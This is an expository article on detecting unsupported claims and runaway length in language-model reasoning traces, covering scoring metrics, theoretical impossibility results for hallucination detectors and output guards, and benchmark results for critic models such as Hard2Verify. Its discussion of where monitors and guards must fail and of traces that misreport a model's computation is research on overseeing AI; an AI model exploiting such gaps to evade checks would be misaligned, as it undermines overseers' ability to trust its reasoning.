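# Automatic detection of ungrounded speculation and unbounded expansion in machine-generated reasoning

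## What the two faults are and how a detector is scored

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 often write out pages of working before they answer a question, and two faults recur in that working. In ungrounded speculation, the model makes an unsupported claim and then relies on it as if it were an established fact. In unbounded expansion, the working keeps growing without getting any further and would stop only at an imposed length limit. People can find both faults by reading, but reading is slow, so there is interest in software that can find them automatically. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), grading 200 mathematical solutions step by step took more than 500 hours of human labour.

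### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working toward an answer. To grade a trace, researchers first split it into steps, usually a sentence or a paragraph each, but they have no agreed rule for where to split. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that the layout of a trace depends on what the model saw in training, so a "step" in one study can be several times as long as a step in another.

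Models write traces because a single run of the network can do only a fixed amount of step-by-step work, however hard the question is. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token it runs its input once through a fixed stack of layers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the trace as the way round this limit. The model writes down a partial result, reads it back on the next run, and continues for as many steps as the problem needs. The paper cites an idealised analysis in which a transformer, the usual network design, can simulate any computation of *t* steps if it may write *t* tokens first. However, the model can also write more than the problem needs.

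Training also affects how long traces get. Developers reward traces that end in correct answers, and the traces of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek-R1, grew longer as its training went on. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1's traces follow a regular pattern in which the model restates the problem, works out a first answer, reconsiders that answer one or more times (typically starting with "Wait" or "Alternatively"), and then commits to a final answer. The reconsideration accounts for most of the difference in trace length between kinds of task.

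*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 review of the evidence, concludes that a written trace often helps the model but is often an imperfect report of the computation that produced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues therefore separate a valid trace, whose steps are correct, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model relied on. Software that only reads the text can test validity, but testing faithfulness takes an experiment, such as changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

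Outsiders cannot always get the reasoning text. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven providers in March 2026 and found that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral gave developers the raw trace, OpenAI and Google gave them only summaries, and xAI gave them nothing.

### False steps and unsupported steps

Here is an invented case. A firm in Lyon orders 12 chairs at 80 euros each. The invoice shows a total of 1,152 euros and no breakdown. The firm gives a model the invoice and asks why the total is more than 12 times 80. The right answer is French sales tax, which is 20%. The model writes:

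| Step | Text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twelve chairs at 80 euros cost 960 euros. | Supported by the question |
| 2 | The invoice is for 1,152 euros, so the extra is 192 euros. | Supported by the invoice and step 1 |
| 3 | 192 is 25% of 960. | False: it is 20% |
| 4 | French sales tax is 20%, so tax does not explain the extra. | Right about the tax rate, but built on step 3 |
| 5 | The chairs came in a single delivery. | True but unsupported |
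| 6 | Perhaps the supplier charged for delivery. | A guess, marked as a guess |
| 7 | The delivery cost 192 euros, which explains the extra. | The guess, now treated as fact |
| 8 | Twelve chairs at 80 euros cost 960 euros, and the invoice is for 1,152 euros. | Repetition |

A step is grounded if one can name what supports it. Support can come from the question (the price of a chair), a source that came with the question (the invoice), common knowledge (the tax rate), or earlier steps that are themselves sound. Step 4 is ungrounded because it starts from the wrong 25%, even though its tax rate and logic are correct. Pandit and colleagues mark such steps as incorrect because their graders give no credit for anything that follows from an earlier mistake, whereas a grader who judged each inference on its own would accept step 4.

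Suppose the supplier's delivery records, which the model never had, show one van on one day. Step 5 would then be true, but the model still had no grounds for writing it. A detector that checks claims against the records would correctly pass the step, while one that checks whether the model had support for its claims would correctly flag it. Conversely, if a typing error had put the invoice total at 1,512 euros, a step that repeated the figure would be grounded in the source but false.

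Published studies often do not make this distinction clearly. *Hard2Verify* labels a step incorrect if it is either wrong or insufficiently justified. The word "hallucination" is even more ambiguous. Lee and Hockenmaier found that most authors use it both for nonsense and for text that departs from its source, while some use it only for claims that the source does not support. Their own scheme has four criteria. Groundedness means that a step agrees with the question and any documents supplied with it. Validity means that it contains no error of logic or calculation. Coherence means that earlier steps have supplied what it needs, and utility means that it helps to reach the right answer. A detector that is good at one of these may be poor at another. In one set of results they review, scores for groundedness and validity were only weakly related.

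A correct answer does not show that the steps were sound. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a finding that, on one set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, 51.8% of traces with a correct final answer contained an error in an earlier step.

### Exploration and speculation

Step 6 of the chair trace has no support, but that is not a fault, because people and models both solve problems by trying out ideas they cannot yet justify. *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025), a paper in formal logic, treats a conjecture as a proposition that is neither true nor false in the shared stock of facts while someone reasons about what would follow from it. The fault starts at step 7, where the model drops "perhaps" and gives a delivery charge of exactly 192 euros without any new evidence.

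In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) give a rule for telling the two apart. They studied DeepSeek-R1 as it turned written requirements into class diagrams, which show the kinds of object in a program and how they relate. They record a minor fault if the model withdraws a guess, gives a reason and leaves nothing unsupported behind, and a serious one if the guess spreads into later design decisions. By this rule, step 6 would have been a minor fault at most if the next line had read "but 192 is exactly 20% of 960, so this is tax".

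The serious version occurs in real traces. Chen and colleagues describe one in which DeepSeek-R1 had to find how many times a baseball player batted in 1977. The model first recalled the statistics with the words "but I'm not sure". In later steps it treated the same figures as confirmed, although it had not checked them.

Some evidence suggests that keeping guesses open to review helps. *Self-Awareness before Action* (2026) tested a method that records its intermediate hypotheses on detective puzzles and what becomes of them. On the hardest puzzles, 22% of the hypotheses had no support. The method flagged 27% of all hypotheses as risky. Later rounds corrected 60% of those, so flagging a guess does not guarantee that the method will return to it.

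Heavy exploration can also be a bad sign. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of reasoning from evidence to the best explanation, found more uncertainty and backtracking around the midpoint of traces that ended in a wrong answer. This is a difference between averages. A detector that just flagged the word "perhaps" would flag step 6 and miss step 7.

Human judges also find this distinction hard. Two annotators separately labeled 40 of the diagram traces. Their agreement score was 94% for mismatches between the reasoning and the finished diagram code, but 62% for faults inside the reasoning, the category that includes speculation. Researchers build and test detectors on labels like these, so some of a detector's apparent errors will be disagreements between people.

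### Three ways for a trace to grow

A long trace may be making progress on a long problem, such as a proof that needs thirty lemmas, with each stretch of text settling something that was open before. Or the trace may be in a loop, repeating the same words, digits or ideas. Step 8 of the chair trace is a single harmless repetition, but if steps 2 to 8 kept repeating, that would be a loop. Or the model may have already found the answer and kept reasoning, which researchers call overthinking. A search for repeated text can miss overthinking because the model may still be producing new ideas.

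One trace can contain more than one of these. Marjanović and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-R1 had to count the ways of seating 8 people at a round table with three friends together. It reached the correct answer, 720, early on. Then it tried fixing one person's seat and got 240, compared the two results, returned to 240 by nearly the same route, and got 480 on its twentieth pass over the problem. The new attempts are overthinking, and the returns to 240 are a loop.

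The same paper calls repeated rechecking of one point "rumination" and allows that a moderate amount may be a useful check. Too much wastes computation and can reduce accuracy. The paper reports that, for each problem, the model did best within a range of lengths and was substantially less accurate beyond it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several studies with the same pattern, in which accuracy rises with length, peaks and then falls.

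Length alone is not enough to detect unbounded expansion, because the best length differs from problem to problem and is unknown in advance. Length does not predict unsupported claims either, at least in the diagram traces, where Rahmanian and colleagues found essentially no correlation between the length of a trace and its number of faults. They also planned to include circular reasoning in their list of faults, but dropped it because the annotators could not agree on where it began.

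In practice, developers set a maximum number of tokens and cut the trace off there. Pandit and colleagues, for example, allowed 32,000 tokens to each model they tested as a critic, which is a model that reads a trace and reports its faulty steps. Such a limit caps computation but doesn't show why a trace reached it. A trace cut off at 32,000 tokens may have been a few lines short of a proof, may have repeated one paragraph since token 5,000, or may have contained the right answer since token 500. The unfinished proof needs more tokens, while the other two traces should be stopped earlier, and the repeating one perhaps restarted as well.

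### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 steps, of which 140 are unsupported and 860 are sound. If it caught 80% of the unsupported steps and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones, that would be a respectable result.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported steps | 112 | 28 | 140 |
| Sound steps | 86 | 774 | 860 |
| All steps | 198 | 802 | 1,000 |

Most of the usual measures come straight from this table.

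- Recall is the share of faulty steps that the detector flags: 112 of 140, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of sound steps that it flags by mistake: 86 of 860, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 112 of 198, or 57%.
- Balanced F1 combines accuracy on sound steps (here 90%) with accuracy on faulty steps (80%) by taking their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.90 × 0.80 / (0.90 + 0.80), or about 0.85.

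The harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low. A program that never flags anything classifies about 86% of these steps correctly, but its accuracy on faulty steps is zero, so its balanced F1 is also zero. Tossing a coin for every step gives 0.5. Pandit and colleagues use the name "balanced F1" to avoid confusion with ordinary F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which would be 0.66 here. In their formula a "positive" is a correct step, whereas in most work on detection it is a fault, so their "true positive rate" is accuracy on sound steps.

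Many detectors give each step a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a step is flagged. AUC measures how well the scores rank faulty steps above sound ones, without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked faulty step scores higher than a randomly picked sound one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, if two faulty steps score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound steps score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the faulty step scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one faulty and one sound step. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Even when the AUC is high, there may be no threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms.

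The invented detector has a balanced F1 of 0.85, yet 43% of its flags are wrong. Sound steps outnumber unsupported ones by about six to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. Precision, unlike balanced F1, depends on the base rate, which is the share of steps that are faulty. In *Hard2Verify*, graders marked 780 of 1,860 steps (42%) incorrect. With the same recall and false positive rate, the detector would be right in 85% of its flags on those steps, but in only 14% on traces where 2% of steps are faulty. Its balanced F1 would be 0.85 in both cases. A score from a test set full of errors therefore gives users little idea of what they would see on ordinary traces, unless they know how common errors are in those traces.

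If a detector wrongly flags 10% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it will flag a much larger share of sound traces. The chance that it flags no step in a sound 30-step trace is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%, so about 96% of such traces get at least one flag. To bring that down to 5%, the false positive rate per step would have to fall to about 0.17%.

A detector's errors are rarely independent, though. Chen and colleagues built a detector that looks up factual claims on the web and passes logical ones to a formal solver, and they ran it on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. Recall averaged 0.80 and precision 0.31. About 44% of the false alarms spread from earlier ones, when the detector misjudged a core statement near the start and then flagged sentences that depended on it. In two traces it caught every real error but raised more than ten flags for each one, a precision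 below 0.1. Such clustering lowers the share of good traces that get a flag. If false flags always hit every step of a trace at once, a 10% rate per step would flag only 10% of good traces, but every step in those traces would be flagged.

Chen and colleagues accept the low precision on purpose. They argue that a missed error sends the reader back to the full text, while a false alarm requires only a quick check. Their display also lets the reader follow a burst of flags back to the statement that caused it. This defence is reasonable when a person is reading, but much weaker for a program that halts the model at the first flag, since by the independent-error estimate it would halt nearly every sound trace of 30 steps.

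## When detection is possible in principle

Better engineering can reduce a detector's errors, but some limits would remain. One limit, from learning theory, is that even an endless supply of true statements may not be enough to show whether a model ever outputs a false one. Another, from computability theory, is that no program can check every case of some kinds of truth, even though people can define them exactly.

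### A game with no last round

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe detection as a game between a detector and an adversary. Both start with a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidates for the set of all true statements. The adversary secretly picks one candidate, *K*, to be the true set, and also picks *G*, the set of everything the model can output. The model hallucinates if *G* contains any statement outside *K*.

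In each round, the adversary shows the detector one true statement. The adversary chooses the order and may repeat statements, but must eventually show every member of *K*. In each round, the detector can make finitely many checks of whether a statement is in *G* or in any given candidate set. It then answers "hallucinates" or "does not hallucinate", and gets no feedback on whether it was right.

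The detector succeeds "in the limit" if all its answers are right from some round onward. It may make any finite number of mistakes before then, and it never has to signal that it has reached that point. This standard is very lenient, so failing to meet it is a strong negative result.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed on a collection of candidates exactly when some program can solve language identification in the limit for that collection. E. Mark Gold posed this problem in 1967, partly to model how children learn a grammar from hearing mostly correct sentences. A language here is a set of strings. The program gets the same endless list of members of *K* and has to settle on which candidate is *K*.

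A program that can identify *K* makes detection easy. In round *t*, the detector takes the program's current guess at *K* and checks the first *t* statements in a list of all possible statements. If any of them is in *G* but not in the guess, it answers "hallucinates". Once the guess has settled on *K*, the detector will reach any given false statement in *G* within finitely many rounds.

Karbasi and colleagues also turn a detector into a program that identifies *K*, by treating the candidates as if they were models. In round *t* the program takes the first *t* candidates and discards any that lacks a statement already shown. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate in place of *G* and names the first one the detector clears. A candidate that lacks some member of *K* is discarded when that member appears. A candidate that contains all of *K* and more is never discarded this way,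 but it counts as a hallucinating model, so the detector eventually rejects it. *K* passes both tests, and only finitely many candidates come before it on the list, so the program's guess eventually settles on *K*.

Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections allow identification. Every candidate needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members that isn't fully contained in any smaller candidate inside it. Once the whole tell-tale has appeared in the list, the program can rule out those smaller candidates. Even the regular languages, one of the simplest families in computer science, fail Angluin's condition. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) compares the tell-tale to a fingerprint and points out that tell-tales must exist and the program must also have a way to obtain them.

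Some infinite collections pass it. Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The single number 6 is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because any candidate that contains 6 contains all of its multiples too. To identify *K*, a program only has to look at the smallest number shown so far. (Karbasi and colleagues give this collection as an example where detection is impossible. That is a slip in the illustration and does not affect the theorem.)

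### A case where every detector fails

In this example, the whole numbers from 1 up stand for statements. The candidates for *K* are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and the infinite set of all these numbers. The model can output any of these numbers, so *G* is the infinite set. The right answer is therefore "hallucinates" if *K* is finite and "does not hallucinate" if *K* is infinite.

Suppose some detector succeeds on every candidate. The adversary shows it the number 1 repeatedly. If this went on forever, *K* would be {1} and the model would be hallucinating, so the detector must eventually output "hallucinates". As soon as it does, the adversary switches to 2 and repeats that. Now *K* could be {1, 2}, so the detector must eventually output "hallucinates" again, and the adversary moves on to 3, and so on. The finished list contains every whole number, so *K* is the infinite set and the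 right answer is "does not hallucinate". But the detector has given the wrong answer at least once for every whole number, so it has been wrong infinitely often and has failed.

In Angluin's terms, the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale. Any finite set of these numbers has a largest member, say 50, so it fits entirely inside the smaller candidate {1, ..., 50}.

Detection can be impossible even when at most one statement is false. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, use a similar argument where the candidates are the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one integer. No program can identify *K* in this collection, because a statement missing from the list may be false or may not have appeared yet. By the theorem of Karbasi and colleagues, no detector can succeed either.

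Charikar and colleagues also discuss a version in which the examples are random draws from *K* rather than a list ordered by an adversary. Even then, if a collection fails Angluin's condition, no program can guarantee that its chance of error falls to zero as examples accumulate.

Tolerating occasional errors does not help either. In the whole-number case, a successful detector would eventually answer "hallucinates" every time if the adversary stayed on one number. The adversary can therefore wait until 99% of all answers so far have been "hallucinates" before moving on. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies errors that never stop but occur at a limited rate, though for programs that generate statements. Its adversary may not repeat examples, because such stalling would inflate the error rate.

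Generating true statements is easier than detecting false ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that if the set of true statements belongs to a countable collection of infinite candidate sets, a program can learn from true examples to eventually output only new true statements. So a model could stop producing falsehoods even where no detector could confirm that it had.

### What labelled falsehoods add

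Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the adversary goes through all possible statements, including false ones, with a correct label on each. The detector answers "hallucinates" if *G* contains any statement that has so far been labeled "false", and otherwise answers "does not hallucinate". This detector is never wrong about a model that outputs only truths. If the model can output a falsehood, that falsehood will eventually appear in the list, and the detector is right from then on. In the whole-number case with *K* = {1, 2, 3}, the label "4 is false" is enough to decide the question.

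Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback and on errors that experts have marked, since false examples carry information that true ones can't. But the proof gives practical detectors less support than this suggests. Its detector is a lookup table, which recognises a false statement only after someone has labelled that exact statement. A real detector trained on labelled steps has to classify steps that nobody has labelled, and the theorem gives no guarantee about those. The paper also leaves open how many false examples a detector needs.

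It also leaves open what happens when labels are wrong. If someone marks even one true statement as false, and the model can output that statement, the lookup detector will answer "hallucinates" forever. Labels from software contain errors of this kind. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared language model judges with human annotators and found that, when the prompt asked about faithfulness, the judges often marked answers as hallucinated that people had marked as factually correct. GPT-5.4 did this most and Claude Opus 4.7 least. Asking about factual correctness instead reduced the bias for nearly all the judges, so some of these apparent errors probably came from confusing unsupported answers with false ones.

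A list of true statements can also become insufficient if a few are missing. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) describes a collection that a program can identify from a complete list but not from one that omits two particular strings.

There are further gaps between the game and the job of checking a reasoning trace:

- There is no time limit. A detector that becomes reliable after a billion years counts as a success, and no round ever comes at which a user can safely rely on "does not hallucinate".
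- The verdict is about the whole model, and for real models it is already known. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, gives a simple bound. If each claim has at least a chance α of being wrong when all earlier claims were right, the chance that *M* claims are all right is at most (1 − α) to the power *M*. With α at 2%, that is about 13% for 100 claims. Someone reading a trace wants to know which claims are the bad ones.
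- There are no prompts. A statement is in *K* or outside it, whatever the question was. *K* can therefore include a step that is true but unsupported, like the single delivery in the chair trace.

The missing prompts are the easiest of these to fix. Each "statement" can be a question paired with a complete trace, and *K* can contain the pairs in which every step has support. The theorem then covers groundedness, but its guarantee of eventual success requires labels for every possible trace on every possible question.

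A detector can always judge single statements correctly in the limit, even from true examples alone. It labels each statement false until the statement appears in the list of truths, and true afterwards. Its label for any given statement is eventually right and stays right. However, this detector isn't useful, because it rejects every truth it has not yet been shown. Success in the limit is therefore weak evidence that a useful detector exists.

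### Truths that no program can sort

The detector in the game can always find out whether a statement belongs to a candidate set, even though for some sets no program could provide that answer. A set is decidable if some program, given any item, always finishes and correctly reports whether the item is in the set.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, apply this idea to guards, programs that block forbidden outputs and pass permitted ones. They prove that, for a model that can output any finite string, an exact guard, one that makes no mistakes, exists if and only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable. If the set is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many strings, because a programmer could fix finitely many mistakes with a table of corrections and have an exact guard. A guard for an undecidable set that lets nothing forbidden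 through must therefore block infinitely many permitted strings.

False statements of arithmetic with both addition and multiplication are one such undecidable set, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but truth is decidable for statements that use only addition. Letting the guard make random choices doesn't solve the problem, because on some output it will still be wrong with probability at least one half.

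None of this sets a minimum for the average error. Amer and colleagues point out that, for any fixed distribution of outputs, some finite set of strings covers all but a tiny share of what the model will produce. A guard that held a correct table for that set and blocked everything else would pass nothing forbidden and would rarely block anything permitted. However, no single algorithm can fill in the table correctly for every finite set.

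A detector might also avoid errors by declining to answer. A system that always abstains is never wrong, so we also need to measure how many cases it answers. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, shows a limit on this coverage. Given a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on sentences that are neither.

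Given such a program *F*, a logician can construct a self-referential sentence *S* that amounts to "*F* does not answer yes to *S*". Because *F* always finishes, the axioms are strong enough to prove what it does on *S*. If *F* answers "yes", then *S* is refutable and the answer should have been "no". If *F* does anything else, *S* is provable and the answer should have been "yes".

Unlike a program that must always finish, one that may run forever can cover every provable or refutable sentence and never be wrong. It searches through all possible proofs and answers when it finds a proof of the sentence or of its negation. If neither proof exists, the search never ends, so its expansion is unbounded.

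### Whether a process will stop

Alan Turing's work of the 1930s shows that no program can determine in general whether such a search will ever end. Suppose a program *H* could determine, for any program and any input, whether the program stops. Then someone could write a program *D* that takes the text of a program and uses *H* to check whether that program stops when given its own text. *D* loops forever if *H* outputs "stops", and stops if *H* outputs "runs forever". When *D* is given its own text, it does the opposite of what *H* outputs, so *H* is wrong about *D* and can't exist.

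This limit also applies to language models that have unlimited room to write. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, started from a system of 1,857 text-rewriting rules that can carry out any computation. They found a system prompt with which Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct applied every rule correctly. Chaining these steps lets the model simulate any algorithm, so a detector that could tell for every starting text whether the process will end would be Turing's impossible *H*. Unlike ordinary chat systems, this set-up needs a string of unlimited length, which the model reads through a moving window.

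Undecidability rules out a detector that is right about every process, but a detector can still be usually right. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested frontier models on programs from SV-COMP, a software verification competition. The models came close to specialised analysers at predicting whether a program stops, but they were much worse at producing valid proofs of their predictions, and their performance fell as the code got longer.

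### What a length limit changes

A model with a maximum output length has only finitely many possible outputs, and every finite set is decidable. Amer and colleagues conclude that an exact guard always exists for outputs up to a given length. In principle, this guard can be a table listing the verdict for each output. But if the underlying set is undecidable, no algorithm can produce the correct table for every length limit. The table would also be too large to use. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a limit of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible outputs has about 150,000 digits. Practical guards need a shorter rule, and the table's existence does not show that such a rule exists.

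Stopping also becomes decidable with a limit, since running a trace up to the limit shows whether it ends on its own or is cut off. But a detector meant to save computation has to predict the outcome early, and there is no mathematical guarantee that a shortcut exists.

Endless repetition is certain in one case. Pakniyat considers a model that always picks the most probable next token and has a fixed context window, which drops the oldest tokens as new ones arrive. The next token then depends only on what is in the window. Since there are finitely many possible windows, one must eventually recur if the model keeps writing, and the text repeats forever from then on. A detector could therefore prove there is a loop by finding the same full window twice. If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as many systems do, a recurring window is no longer proof, because different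 tokens can follow the same window.

Even without randomness, this proof comes too late to be much use. GPT-2 has a window of 1,024 tokens, so the number of possible windows has more than 4,800 digits, and the guaranteed repeat may not occur within any practical time. No window can recur until the window is full, because until then each new token makes the text longer. Generation normally ends once the window is full, so in an ordinary trace a detector has to use repeated words or ideas in a partly filled window to estimate whether the model will stop repeating itself.

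## Hard2Verify: judging every step of a proof

The limits in the last section still allow a detector to be right most of the time, so researchers have to measure how good detectors are in practice. The most direct detector is a second model that reads the trace and judges each step. Mathematical proofs are well suited to testing such a model because experts can usually settle whether a step holds.

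### Critics and process reward models

A critic is an ordinary language model prompted to find faulty steps. The prompt that Pandit and colleagues wrote for *Hard2Verify* includes a problem and a solution with numbered steps. The model must give its reasoning about each step, then finish with a list marking each step yes or no. This takes no special training, so any new model can serve as a critic the day it comes out.

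Developers train a process reward model to score each step, and a step counts as faulty if its score falls below some threshold. This training, called process supervision, became well known through *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, which used step labels from people. Human labels are expensive, so later projects generated labels automatically. One common method is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and score the step by how often the final answer is correct.

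Pandit and colleagues point out that a score like this measures whether a step could still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. In the chair trace, the unsupported claim that the chairs came in a single delivery doesn't prevent the right answer, so it could score well. The method also needs a short final answer to check, which a proof doesn't have.

The standard test for both kinds of detector was ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none. They stopped at the first error because it is hard to say whether a later step that uses a wrong result is itself wrong, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LSR-Ben*.

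By 2025 the best process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, had a balanced F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench (these papers multiply the score by 100). But the benchmark's problems had been public for years, so models may have seen the solutions in training. About 90% of the problems also had a short final answer, so a critic could spot a bad solution without checking the steps.

### How the experts graded

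*Hard2Verify*, from October 2025, uses 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a step-by-step proof for every problem. Pandit and colleagues removed badly formatted attempts, leaving 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Of these solutions, 78.5% were to open-ended problems. The solutions are finished write-ups, not the rough working that came before them.

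Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63. The annotators could use the internet, mathematical software and language models.

The grading rules are strict about support:

- A step that uses a theorem is correct only if the theorem's conditions hold and the step applies it properly.
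- "Case 2 is similar" passes only if the annotator checks that the argument for case 1 really does carry over.
- If a proof forgets a case, there is no sentence that contains the mistake, so the annotator marks the step that draws the conclusion.
- A step built on an earlier error is wrong, like step 4 of the chair trace.

The labels do not separate false steps from unsupported ones, so a critic's score does not show which kind the critic catches better.

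The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong steps. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 4 of these in 72 attempts, although more than half of its steps were correct.

### Strong critics and weak ones

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 critics and process reward models. These are some of the results:

| Detector | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Balanced F1, all steps | Balanced F1, first error |
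|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 2.5 |

The weak critics fail by accepting nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B accepted more of the correct steps than GPT-5 did, but it caught only about 79 of the 780 wrong ones. The ranking roughly follows how well the models solve hard problems themselves, so a critic may need some minimum mathematical ability to notice a mistake.

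GPT-5's figures work out to about 614 true flags and 61 false ones, a precision of 91%. On traces where only 2% of steps are wrong, the same error rates would give a precision of about 22%.

GPT-5's false flags were spread unevenly across proofs. It wrongly flagged 5.6% of correct steps, and solutions average about nine steps, so if its errors were independent, it would have flagged roughly 40% of the sound proofs. It flagged only 6 of the 42, or 14%. Either the false flags cluster in a few proofs, or most of them are in proofs with a real error elsewhere. The second case would be less of a nuisance, since those proofs need attention anyway.

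Finding the first error is harder. The critic must name the exact step in a flawed proof, which GPT-5 did 63% of the time, and report no error in a sound one. Near misses get no credit, so a critic that marks errors from step 5 onward when the mistake is in step 4 gets most of the step labels right but the first error wrong. The prompt also accounts for part of the gap. When Pandit and colleagues took the first "no" from GPT-5's step-by-step verdicts instead of asking for the first error directly, its score rose from 69.7 to 75.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points, but several weaker models got worse.

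The first-error task is also where Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3, even though the researchers tuned each reward model's threshold on 100 Hard2Verify solutions. Pandit and colleagues describe 37.3 as well below random guessing, which they put at 50 by assuming a guesser that is right half the time on sound proofs and half the time on flawed ones. That baseline is too high for this task, and the reward model did poorly but better than chance. A program that tossed a coin for each step of a nine-step sound proof would judge every step correctly only about once in 500 tries.

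Hard2Verify also compares checking with solving. It finds that models label a larger share of steps correctly than they write correctly, and presents this as a reason for some optimism about verification. But a critic that approved every step would label exactly as many steps correctly as the solver wrote correctly, so exceeding that share requires only a little skill at finding errors.

### Filling in the missing argument

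The mistakes that critics miss are often steps that lack support. Pandit and colleagues looked at proofs that Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model from ByteDance, had approved. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials are equal at a single point, then treated them as identical. (*x* and *x*² are equal at 1 but are different polynomials.) The annotators caught this error, but the critic did not mention it. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out, and the critic approved that step too.

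One reason is that a model able to complete an argument may fill a gap without noticing that the author left it. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, describe gpt-oss-120b inventing a justification that a proof lacked and then accepting the proof. They found that other models did this too. This is a serious problem for detecting ungrounded speculation, which requires judging whether the trace itself supplies the support.

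One of their remedies makes use of the habit. A prompt called Proof Repair tells the critic to fix the proof, and then to reject it if the fix was more than trivial. It was one of 12 prompts that together led gpt-oss-120b to the right error in nearly all of 140 flawed proofs. The strictest single prompt managed 108. (GPT-5 Mini had written the descriptions of those errors, and the researchers checked only 15 by hand.)

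Strict prompts can also lead to correct proofs being rejected, though. Some of the 12 rejected more than a third of them. A different step-by-step prompt from an earlier benchmark cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sound proofs and on flawed ones) by 27%, because the model began to reject good proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a critic going line by line can miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent gap.

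### Newer models

There seem to be no published *Hard2Verify* scores for GPT-5.5 or anything later. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the benchmark's original prompt in *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), about the same as GPT-5's 85.8.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-5.5 in a similar way on harder mathematics. It uses 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, each judged by experts. The selection favoured proofs on which an earlier checking model had given inconsistent verdicts, so the set is harder than a random sample. The critic gives a verdict on the whole proof and explains it, and another model compares the explanation with the expert's.

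| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

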